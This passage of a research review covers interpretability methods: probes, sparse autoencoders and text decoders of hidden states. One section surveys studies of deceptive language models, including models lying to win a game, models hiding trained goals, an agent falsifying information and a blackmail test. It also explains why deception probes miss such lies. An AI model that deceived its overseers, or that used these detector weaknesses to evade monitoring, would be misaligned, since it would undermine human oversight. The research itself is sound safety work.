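Kamath, Schuster, Vajjala and Reddy earlier took a more direct approach in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave models an ambiguous sentence with two explicit statements, one for each reading, and compared the models' choices with people's. Their datasets contain almost 1,000 sentences with a range of quantifiers and similar words, and they tested models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Some models were more than 90% accurate at identifying the reading people preferred. But both statements spell out their readings, so a model could do well by picking the more plausible situation.

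A third approach is to have a model translate a sentence into a logical formula, which forces it to choose one reading. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023), models that could produce one reading of an ambiguous sentence tended never to produce the other. Overall, their scope preferences agreed with people's. But for most of the scope examples, the model assigned the same extreme probability to every sentence, so its preference may have depended on the construction and very little on the particular nouns and verbs.

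### What happens inside the model?

No published experiment appears to have located the two readings of a sentence with ambiguous quantifier scope in a language model's hidden states, either by probing those states or by intervening on them. Work on the scope of negation is only a partial substitute, because it often concerns which words a "not" applies to, which grammar usually determines.

The experiments on ambiguity that do exist point in different directions. Gurnee and colleagues made an artificial ambiguity by replacing the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the name. They varied the proportions over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the hidden state h lay on the line between the states for the two pure names, h(A) and h(B):

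share = (h − h(B)) · (h(A) − h(B)) / |h(A) − h(B)|²

The share is 1 for country A and 0 for country B. In early layers, the share changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about a third of the way through the model, it stayed near one end as the mixture changed, then switched sharply to the other. Even when the mixture was at its most ambiguous, later states mostly favoured one country or the other.

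If scope worked the same way, a model would settle on one reading at some depth, and an experimenter could look for the two clusters. But a model might keep both readings, as Oh and colleagues found for the literal and figurative meanings of idioms. A blend of two country names also never occurs in ordinary text, where a model has no reason to treat a name as half France and half China.

There is also a serious possibility that a model leaves scope undecided and so does not represent it. In most texts, nothing later depends on whether the students read the same book. Because the inverse reading entails the weaker surface reading, a model that recorded only the surface reading would never attribute to the writer a claim the sentence doesn't make. By contrast, Phi-2 could not sensibly continue the "hot dog" sentence without choosing between food and an animal.

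Even if a model tracks who read which book, that information may not be in any one hidden state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed models that had read a series of operations on labelled boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the hidden state at the last token of the question didn't consistently encode the overall state of the boxes. The paper takes this as evidence that language models don't keep a full record at that position.

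The full stop is another obvious place to look, since McCoy and colleagues could recover whole sentences from it. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to test whether punctuation tokens, which are surprisingly important, are necessary and sufficient to preserve a model's performance. A search for scope should cover the full stop, the quantifiers, the nouns and the position where the model answers.

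### Using a property without naming it

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model can use a property of a text while the property's name is absent from the readout. They gave the model the same passage after one of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which required using a property of the passage, and the other asked it to name that property. The properties included the author's dialect, the tone, the level of formality, and whether an upcoming clause was singular or plural.

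The property's name appeared at several positions under the Jacobian lens when the model had to name the property, but at few or none when it only had to predict the next word. The model still used the property correctly in its predictions. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". The example for grammatical number is weaker evidence, because the model continued the plural clause with "abstained", which is also the singular form.

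In a related experiment on tense and part of speech, with 24 texts for each property, Gurnee and colleagues built a linear probe for each property and removed the part that lay along token directions. A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. They also told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. Instructions of this kind typically raised the lens score of the property's name by several standard deviations but moved the probe's reading by no more than about one. The name and the property itself can therefore change independently.

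By analogy, a readout of "Every student read a book" could show no sign of scope even if the model has settled on a reading. The analogy also suggests asking the model a question whose answer depends on the reading, though the answer doesn't have to name the reading. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the first letter of a line's character count, number tokens appeared at even more positions than when they asked for the count itself.

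The result may not apply directly to scope. Dialect and tense show in spelling and verb forms, and a model has to track them to predict the next word, whereas scope doesn't show in the words and seldom affects the next one. "British" and "past" are also single words, so asking for them gives the lens something to show. Asking about scope might bring out "same", "each" or nothing recognisable.

The questions also came before the passage, so they were already in the model's context when it processed the text. A name that appears only after such a question might refer to something the model computed only because it was asked. For dialect, the next-word predictions show that the model uses the property even without being asked, but there is no equivalent evidence for scope.

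If someone asks "Did they read the same book?", a readout of "same" may also just echo the question. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear in the lens on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

### An experiment on scope

A good experiment would hold the sentence constant and set the reading beforehand, without describing different events. The introduction could be one of these two sentences:

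- "The teacher means one particular book, not just any book."
- "The teacher means any book, not just one particular book."

Both introductions contain the same words. The next sentence is the teacher's claim, "Every student read a book." The facts follow, listing what Ana, Ben and Cleo read, and then the question "Was the teacher right?" Because the facts come after the claim, the hidden state at the claim's full stop can't depend on them. Each introduction appears with both versions of the facts, so the reading and the situation vary independently.

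| Introduction | All read *Emma* | All read different books |
|---|---|---|
| Any book (surface scope) | yes | yes |
| One particular book (inverse scope) | yes | no |

The first step is to check that the model gives these answers. If it outputs "yes" in all four cases, it may be using only the surface reading, in which case there is no scope difference to find in its hidden states.

The second step is to train a linear probe to distinguish the two introductions using the hidden states at every token and layer of the teacher's claim. The probe should then be tested on verbs and nouns absent from its training data, such as "visited" and "museum" after training on "read" and "book". It should also be tested on new wordings of the introduction, including some that put the intended option last, such as "Not just any book: the teacher means one particular book". Otherwise, the probe might only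 detect which phrase came most recently.

A further control puts an unrelated sentence, such as "Every student left", after the same introductions. If the probe works equally well on these prompts, it is detecting information carried over from the introduction rather than the scope of the claim. The precision of the results depends mostly on the number of different verb-and-noun combinations, because prompts that share one are not independent. With 100 unseen combinations and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

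The third step tests whether the model uses what the probe found. An experimenter would take the difference between the average states for the two introductions, shift the state in one prompt along it, and let the model answer. Shifting from inverse to surface scope should turn the single "no" into a "yes", but so would anything that makes the model more agreeable. Shifting from surface to inverse scope is more informative, because it should turn "yes" into "no" when the books differ and leave "yes" alone when everyone read *Emma*. A general push towards "no" would tend to change both answers. Also asking "Was the teacher wrong?", which reverses the expected answers, would give another check.

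A model could pass the first step without using the shifted states, because it can attend back to the introduction when it answers, much as Bogdan and Lindsey's model attended back to Alice's own tokens. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test while preventing tokens after the claim from attending to the introduction. If the model then answers at chance, the claim's own hidden states probably don't carry the reading in a form the model can use.

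Even if a direction passed all three steps on "Every student read a book", it might not represent scope. When "a book" takes wide scope, the speaker may have a particular book in mind, so a direction for "the speaker means a specific thing" would also pass. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) raises this issue for a sentence about rovers that must each avoid "a hazardous area". The paper's representation of the reading with one shared area is also compatible with analyses in which the phrase refers to a specific area, or in which a function picks one out.

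"Every student didn't pass" removes that alternative, because neither of its readings involves a particular thing that the speaker has in mind. It can mean that no student passed ("every" takes wide scope) or that not all of them did ("not" takes wide scope). Wide-scope "every" gives the weaker reading with "a book" but the stronger one here, because if no student passed, then not all of them did. A direction that marks wide-scope "every" should therefore carry over from one sentence to the other, while one that marks the stronger claim should label the readings in reverse.

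Grammar provides a test that needs no introduction at all. A quantifier normally can't take scope outside its own clause, as *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* illustrates with two sentences:

- "A student from every department was at the party."
- "A student who was from every department was at the party."

The first sentence can mean that each department had a student there, but the second can't. "Every department" is inside the clause that begins with "who", so the second sentence has to be about one student who belonged to all the departments. That meaning is odd, so a model that relied on plausibility would give both sentences the same sensible reading. If the direction from the earlier steps marks scope, it should separate the two sentences.

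## What follows for methods that break a hidden state into features?

A researcher needs labelled sentences and a good guess about what the model represents to search for a scope direction, but not to train a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's hidden states and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one stands for a single concept. A feature can stand for something that no token names, because the dictionary comes from the hidden states rather than the vocabulary. But each feature is still one direction, and the autoencoder still reads one hidden state at a time.

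### Three assumptions

A token readout assumes that one token names a concept, that one direction carries it, and that a reader can find it at one position. These assumptions can fail separately. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, no food word ranked near the top at "dog" in "hot dog", yet a single direction separated the food from the animal. In Llama-3.1-8B, each length of gap between two months had a different vector. In GPT-OSS, changing a word's grammatical role required changing the hidden states at several tokens.

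| Method | Assumes a one-token name | Assumes one direction | Assumes one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, Jacobian lens | yes | yes | yes |
| Template lens | no | yes | yes |
| Linear probe | no | yes | usually |
| Sparse autoencoder | no | yes | usually |
| Activation patching | no | no | no |

Because this is usually the case, a researcher can average over several positions, as the counting study did. Activation patching needs none of the three assumptions, but it doesn't describe the information it moves.

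### How a sparse autoencoder works

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. For a hidden state x, an encoder calculates one activation per feature:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

The function σ prevents negative activations and sets most of them to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state:

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

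Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and its activation determines how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. S(f) penalizes using many features, with strength λ. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Leask and colleagues studied eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. The autoencoders had between 768 and 98,304 features, of which 35 to 44 were active on an average token. The largest autoencoder had a 58% lower error than the smallest.

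A trained feature is only a numbered direction, so it has to be labeled. Usually a person or a language model reads the passages on which the feature is most active and describes what they have in common. Public dashboards also list the tokens that each feature makes more likely.

This procedure doesn't require a feature to have a one-token name. For example, the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features has a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary with 768 has no similar feature. The smaller autoencoder also made larger errors on text where the "make sure" feature was active. A dictionary could also have a feature for "hot dog".

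### A feature for cats as the subject

Separate features for the words and the roles in "Cats chase dogs" would leave out who does the chasing, so the dictionary would need one feature for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". An autoencoder could learn these features if the model gives each word-role pair its own direction.

Zhang and McCoy showed that this works on their small, closed set of subject–verb–object sentences, where 77 occupations in two roles and five verbs give 159 word–role pairs. Instead of training an autoencoder, they calculated one feature per pair from their fitted word and role vectors. For six models, these features rebuilt the sentence representations with an average R² of 0.96. The feature for a pair was more active on sentences with that pair than on sentences without it 95–100% of the time, compared with 73–98% for ordinary autoencoders trained on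 the same representations.

Ordinary text has no such short list. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) consider a network that stores an ordered pair as x + A · y, where the matrix A moves the second item into different directions. An autoencoder would list each concept v twice, as v and as A · v, without showing that the two are related. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echo features.

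If the network multiplies the two items instead, m concepts can produce m² directions, so the largest GPT-2 dictionary, with 98,304 features, could cover all ordered pairs of only 313 concepts.

Rare pairs are also hard to learn because the training data contains few examples of them. If "inspiring" and "architecture" were independent and each active on one token in 10,000, they would occur together on one token in 100 million. The 300 million tokens used to train the GPT-2 autoencoders would then contain about three examples of the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas call content that a dictionary misses in this way "dark matter". They think it might also include binding tags like those Feng and Steinhardt found. These tags only need to differ from each other within a text, so there may be no recurring direction for an autoencoder to learn.

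This argument is about idealised networks, and Wattenberg and Viégas call it conjectural. They cite suggestive evidence from an earlier dictionary, which had one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. Echo features could explain this, but so could the training objective, which can produce narrow features on its own.

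### Concepts in new combinations

Autoencoders can struggle with new combinations of concepts even when order doesn't matter. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained autoencoders on artificial data in which, for example, concept 1 occurred with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3. The autoencoders often failed to recover the right concepts when tested on combinations absent from training, such as concept 1 with concept 3.

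An experiment to find the cause replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input. This did not close the gap when the method used the autoencoder's own dictionary, but recovery was nearly perfect with the true dictionary. The main problem was therefore the learned directions, not the idea of sparse features. On real hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, the slower method with a better-trained dictionary beat standard autoencoders on all eight classification datasets.

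The paper also weakens the assumption that one direction is enough to recover a concept. A model may add a concept along one direction, but a linear probe may be unable to recover it if many other concepts share the space. Ignoring constant factors, recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while many models have around 4,000.

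### Features that split, merge and go silent

A dictionary's features also depend on its size. An earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. To test whether larger dictionaries only make finer distinctions, Leask and colleagues moved features from one dictionary into another and measured the error. Some features could replace existing ones, but others added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

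Features can also merge. Suppose a model represents a blue square as the sum of two perpendicular directions, "blue" and "square", each of length 1. Two separate features would rebuild the state with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" feature would rebuild it equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The single feature has the lower sparsity penalty whether the penalty adds up activations or counts active features. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary therefore tends to learn nine combinations instead of six basic features.

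An autoencoder could learn a feature for "hot dog" just because the two words often occur together, so finding one wouldn't show that the model represents the phrase as a food. Showing that would take other evidence, such as whether the feature is also active on other foods or how it affects what the model writes next.

Leask and colleagues tested how often features are combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke the "Albert Einstein" feature into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the "rugby" feature included words starting with "R" and references to Ireland. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature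 directions, so many features may not break down cleanly. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, at least in the two models they studied.

The sparsity penalty can also stop a general feature from activating when it should. In a language model, the vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus whatever is specific to corgis. An autoencoder could activate a "dog" feature and a "corgi" feature together, but it would be sparser to include the dog part in the "corgi" feature and activate only that one. The "dog" feature would then be inactive on corgis, even though the model represents them as dogs. Researchers call this absorption. Because of it, a detector built from the "dog" feature could work on most dogs and fail on a few breeds without any sign of a problem.

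### Parents and children

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) changed the design to reflect such hierarchies. The top level is an ordinary autoencoder with relatively few features. Each feature has its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 sub-features, which works in a low-dimensional space and runs only when the parent feature is active. A sub-feature therefore can't turn off its parent. In one example, the parent responds to marriage and its sub-features to divorce, engagement and weddings.

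Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion hidden states from Gemma 2-2B. It rebuilt hidden states better than a standard autoencoder with a dictionary the same size as the design's top level, and they report that its features were at least as interpretable. The design needed little extra computation because most of its small autoencoders are inactive at any time.

A hierarchy of this kind suits category relations, such as corgis being a type of dog, better than it suits grammatical roles. Each parent can have only one active child, so a "dog" parent couldn't mark both the breed and the role. Every noun would also need its own "subject" and "object" children, so the number of features would still grow with the number of noun-role pairs.

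### Do a few features carry a relation?

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) examines four relations between word meanings: synonymy (the same meaning), antonymy (the opposite meaning), hypernymy (a more general word, as "animal" is for "dog") and hyponymy (a more specific word). Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs per relation from WordNet, a database of word meanings, along with 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes.

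They then ran sparse autoencoders on the hidden states and selected the features with the largest weights in a probe. They tested whether these features were necessary by setting them to zero for related pairs, and whether the features were sufficient by adding them to unrelated pairs. The last two columns show the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Relation | Probe accuracy, Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Lost the right label when features were removed | Switched to this label when features were added |
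|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68% | 73% | 98% | 62% | 79% |
| Hyponymy | 58% | 64% | 84% | 41% | 75% |
| Hypernymy | 54% | 56% | 75% | 35% | 69% |
| Synonymy | 49% | 54% | 74% | 24% | 66% |

Accuracy is reported for the best layer, and guessing would give 20%. In Llama, the features clearly affect the probe, since removing random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2, removing the features changed at most 14% of the labels.

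These results took hundreds of features. Diera and Scherp considered at most 327 features, 1% of the dictionary, and kept the smallest number that produced at least 90% of the effect of all 327. This was 256 for Llama and 296 for the smaller models. If all 327 contributed equally, 295 would be enough, and 296 was the next size they tried. So within these 327 features, the signal is spread almost evenly in the smaller models and is only slightly concentrated in Llama. The rule also doesn't measure evidence outside the top 1%.

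The results for the direction of the relation were mixed. Swapping the two words in a sentence should turn hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa. When Diera and Scherp did this with Llama, probe accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy. The probe therefore relied partly on the two words being related and did not fully distinguish which was more general. Averaging over tokens may have contributed, because it discards the position of each word. Diera and Scherp report effects only on the probe's labels and don't claim that the features change what the model writes.

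### Which tokens is a feature about?

A feature's label doesn't specify which part of the text the feature describes, sometimes called the feature's scope (in a different sense from quantifier scope). For example, if a text lists three fruits and a "fruit" feature is active at the third, the feature could describe only that word or the whole list.

Several methods can be used to decide which words a feature covers, and they can disagree. Counting every token that the model has read doesn't help, because it gives every feature at that position the same scope. For a feature that represents a list of three fruits, looking for the words that the feature is correlated with gives all three, which shows what the feature is about. Removing the feature and checking which predictions get worse shows where the model uses it. This gives only the second and third fruits, because the model can't know that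 the list contains fruits until it has read the first.

When one hidden state contains facts about several things, as in Bogdan and Lindsey's lists of characters, the labels on an autoencoder's features may not show which thing each fact is about. A dictionary might have one feature for bravery in the current character and another for bravery in the previous character. Both could be labelled "brave", because their most active passages would all describe brave people.

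### What labels and steering miss

Autoencoders don't assume that features correspond to tokens, but labelling features by the tokens they promote brings that assumption back. Dashboards find these tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding, which is the logit lens applied to a feature. As with any token readout, some tokens always rank highest, even when the feature aligns with none of them. A feature that mainly supplies information to attention at later positions may therefore be labelled with words that rank highly by accident. Nadaf's task vectors steered models correctly but decoded to incoherent tokens, which shows that a direction can be useful even when its token list is meaningless.

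One alternative is to group the tokens. *Sparse Readout Prism* finds recurring directions in the unembedding and can use them to express the difference between two tokens' scores as a sum of contributions. This method accounted for 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points more of the tested differences than the best of six simpler methods. Its directions may produce more stable labels than individual tokens do, but they can still describe only what the unembedding reads.

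Steering has a related problem. To steer a model, a researcher adds or subtracts a feature's direction and hopes that the behaviour changes to match the label. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example in which attention copies information from the previous token:

t′(i) = t(i) + A · t(i − 1)

If v is the direction for toxic content, v marks the current token as toxic and A · v marks the previous token as toxic. The last word of a prompt is often harmless in itself, so a probe trained on it might learn only A · v and still predict toxic replies well. But subtracting A · v leaves v in place, and v may matter more for the next word, so the best direction for predicting the model's behavior can differ from the best one for controlling it.

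The effects of features on behaviour also don't add up exactly when several features change at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measured this in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The sum of the individual effects usually explained most of the variation in behaviour, but never all of it. The unexplained part was smaller for copying text and for subject–verb agreement than for a test of factual knowledge.

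### Who is deceiving whom?

These limits matter in practice for detecting deception. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025), models played a game in which lying helped them win, and models from every family tested lied. Features that had been automatically labeled as related to deception were rarely active when the models lied, and steering with more than 100 of these features did not prevent the lying.

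One likely reason is that the labels come from text about deception, and ordinary text can discuss deception without deceiving anyone.

| Situation | Deception is a topic | The model is deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises a fraud trial | yes | no |
| A user admits to having lied to a friend | yes | no |
| The model reports the results of tests that it never ran | no | yes |

A detector that also registered the participants could still fail, because "the assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant" contain the same three concepts. A linear probe could distinguish them if the hidden state encoded who deceives whom. But the probe would have to learn that encoding, and its training examples may not require this.

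Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the usual method for training deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same factual statement. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions. Because the model is always the supposed deceiver, the probe can do this without identifying who is deceiving.

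Natarajan and colleagues tested such a probe on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets of more realistic deception. Its average AUC, the probability that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, was 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. On questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it could otherwise state correctly, the AUC was only 0.374. According to earlier work they cite, these probes also flag harmless fiction and role-play. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation between probes, and the training facts for 2.5%.

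*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows more directly that a probe can detect the instruction instead of the lie. If a model lies at rate d(honest) under the honest instruction and at rate d(deceptive) under the deceptive one, the two labels agree at the rate

½ · [(1 − d(honest)) + d(deceptive)]

With invented rates of 10% and 60%, they agree only 75% of the time. In a control experiment, probes still separated the two instructions when the inserted answers stated no value that could be true or false.

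The closest published test of whether detectors confuse one party with another uses role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's default answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes seemed to work, with scores between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the normal prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When both true and false answers followed the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33.

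Two further tests help explain the failures. In one, the model played a character who privately held a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13". Of nine earlier probes and variants, four almost perfectly separated what was true from what Nora believed, four did so partly, scoring between 0.62 and 0.79, and one ranked every answer the wrong way round. In the other test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. Eight of the nine scored below chance, which suggests that they were partly detecting whether an answer followed the instruction.

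Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Its perfect scores on the confounder tests are less surprising, since they designed its training data to remove those confusions. Earlier probes therefore failed partly because of their training data, and their failure does not prove that no suitable direction exists.

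None of these tests swaps who deceives whom. A direct test would use pairs of conversations with nearly the same words, where the assistant misleads the customer in one and the customer misleads the assistant in the other. If a detector scores both alike, it is responding to the topic of deception rather than to which party is deceiving the other.

A detector can also measure the right thing and still be hard to use. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) detected falsified information in an AI agent's recorded actions with an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. At the 2% threshold, an honest agent that takes 50 turns would trigger one false alarm on average. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a probe for whether a model believes it is being honest will not flag a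 model that sincerely believes in a harmful course of action.

### Where features work

Feature methods are still useful, especially when a concept's identity matters more than its role. In the best-known example, Anthropic steered Claude with a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", remained coherent. A bridge has a fixed identity, like the countries for which token swaps worked best.

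Leask and colleagues suggest trying autoencoders with several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable if the goal is to find a useful direction rather than a complete inventory of the model's concepts. The results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that better training could also remove some of the current errors.

Probes can also work well. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), four lie probes reached an AUC of at least 0.98 in one test on every model except the smallest. In models trained to have hidden goals, a probe distinguished false denials of a goal from honest ones in all but one model. Its AUC on that model was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may have lacked information about its goal without the example.

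The method included adding the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and reading the hidden states after it. The question specifies whose honesty is being judged, which a plain deception detector does not. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the probe that fell from 0.90 to 0.33 in the role-play test also relied on a follow-up question, "Did you lie?"

Features can be informative even when their labels aren't. In a separate experiment on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and found that overall patterns of feature activity separated deceptive from compliant answers. They call this evidence, which consists of heatmaps and two-dimensional plots, preliminary, but it suggests that their autoencoders captured a difference that the "deception" labels missed.

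## What can read phrases and structure instead?

A method that describes hidden states in sentences could distinguish "the assistant deceives the user" from "the user deceives the assistant". Several methods now pass a hidden state to a language model, the decoder, which produces a phrase, a paragraph or the answer to a question.

Decoding a hidden state into sentences brings a new problem, because an English sentence has to assign roles. If a decoder found only "assistant", "user" and "deceive" in a hidden state, it would still write a complete sentence with whichever roles seemed most likely. A reader couldn't tell whether the hidden state specified who deceives whom or the decoder filled it in.

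### Do hidden states contain the roles?

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (*A Bag of Concepts?*, 2026) tested how much information about roles a hidden state contains and how much of it the Jacobian lens captures. They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted, which noun came first and the grammatical construction. They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence to detect whether a given noun was the one acting. Some probes used the whole state, some used only a mixture of 16 token directions from the lens, and some used only the remainder.

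| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| 16 token directions | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The token directions carry less information about roles than random directions do, and the part of the state that the lens does not use carries almost all of it. A decoder that receives the whole state has access to that information.

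The probes did not learn a general direction for "the one acting", however. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two noun pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%. They attribute this to the probing setup. A tensor product of words and roles would also predict trouble, because subtracting "the nurse treated the doctor" from "the doctor treated the nurse" leaves

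(doctor − nurse) × (agent − patient)

where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. This product depends on the nouns, so a probe that learned it from a doctor and a nurse has no reason to work on a driver and a passenger. That explains an accuracy near 50%, though not one well below it.

### Letting the model describe its own state

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses an ordinary language model as the decoder, with no extra training. The researcher writes a prompt that invites a description, such as a list of names with short explanations, and ends it with a placeholder, then replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the one under study and lets the model continue. Superscopes, a 2025 refinement, amplifies the vector before inserting it so that weak features have more influence on the description.

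Neither method needs a one-token name, because the decoder can write several words. But the prompt determines the kind of answer. After a list of people and their professions, a model will tend to write a profession, even if the inserted state contains no information about one.

### The oracle lens

The oracle lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, extends the template lens to phrases that aren't on a fixed list. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 by training two more models.

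The first, the reconstructor, learns to turn a phrase into its template vector. Its training data are template vectors for phrases from the assistant's own outputs, and the researchers freeze it once it has learned the task. The second, the oracle, receives a hidden state and proposes phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor's vectors for those phrases can rebuild the state. To read a state h, the researchers sample K phrases, look up their vectors t₁ to t_K, and choose amounts a₁ to a_K that minimise

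|h − (a₁·t₁ + … + a_K·t_K)|², with every amount at least zero

The restriction matters for interpretation because otherwise a phrase could help to describe a state that points away from it. For example, if h is (3, 1) and two phrases have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1), the best unrestricted amounts are 3 and −1. With the restriction, the second phrase's amount is zero.

On new transcripts, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the assistant's hidden states on average, after a rescaling that keeps the most variable directions from dominating. In the researchers' examples, each readout has ten four-token phrases.

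The oracle's phrases can convey much more than a token list. At the indentation before a buggy function's return statement, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which are the bug and the error it causes. In the blackmail test, where the Jacobian lens shows only "black", the oracle produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and".

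At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the next few words. At punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, they are often comments on the situation instead. Continuations sampled from the model at those boundaries contained only ordinary next text, such as "return d", so the comments are unlikely to be predictions of what the model was about to write.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer false details than the natural language autoencoders described below, whose decoder and reconstructor are trained together. A reconstructor that keeps learning can adapt to whatever the decoder writes, including false details that happen to be useful. The oracle lens's reconstructor is frozen, and the rebuilt state has to be a plain sum of its vectors. Their expectation rests on this reasoning rather than on a measured rate.

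It also doesn't guarantee that the roles in a phrase come from the state. Templates come from the states just before a phrase, so the vectors for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" could differ only because the next word is "dogs" in one case and "cats" in the other. A fairer comparison would use phrases with the same first word, such as "dogs chase cats" and either "dogs flee cats" or "dogs are chased by cats", and check which fits the state better.

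### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, but compresses the hidden state into text instead of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a verbalizer turns a hidden state h into an explanation z of a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns z back into a vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies h. Training minimises the average of

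|h − reconstructor(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward. Without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each state. The rebuilt vectors then explain 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60–80%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the oracle lens's 31%, which uses a different scale and counts only what a sum of template vectors can express.

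The explanations can express propositions that a list of tokens cannot. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that, well before it replied, the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for training examples that could cause this and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers.

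The researchers also used the explanations to change Opus 4.6's behaviour as it completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the hidden state. At high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

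### How much of the text is true?

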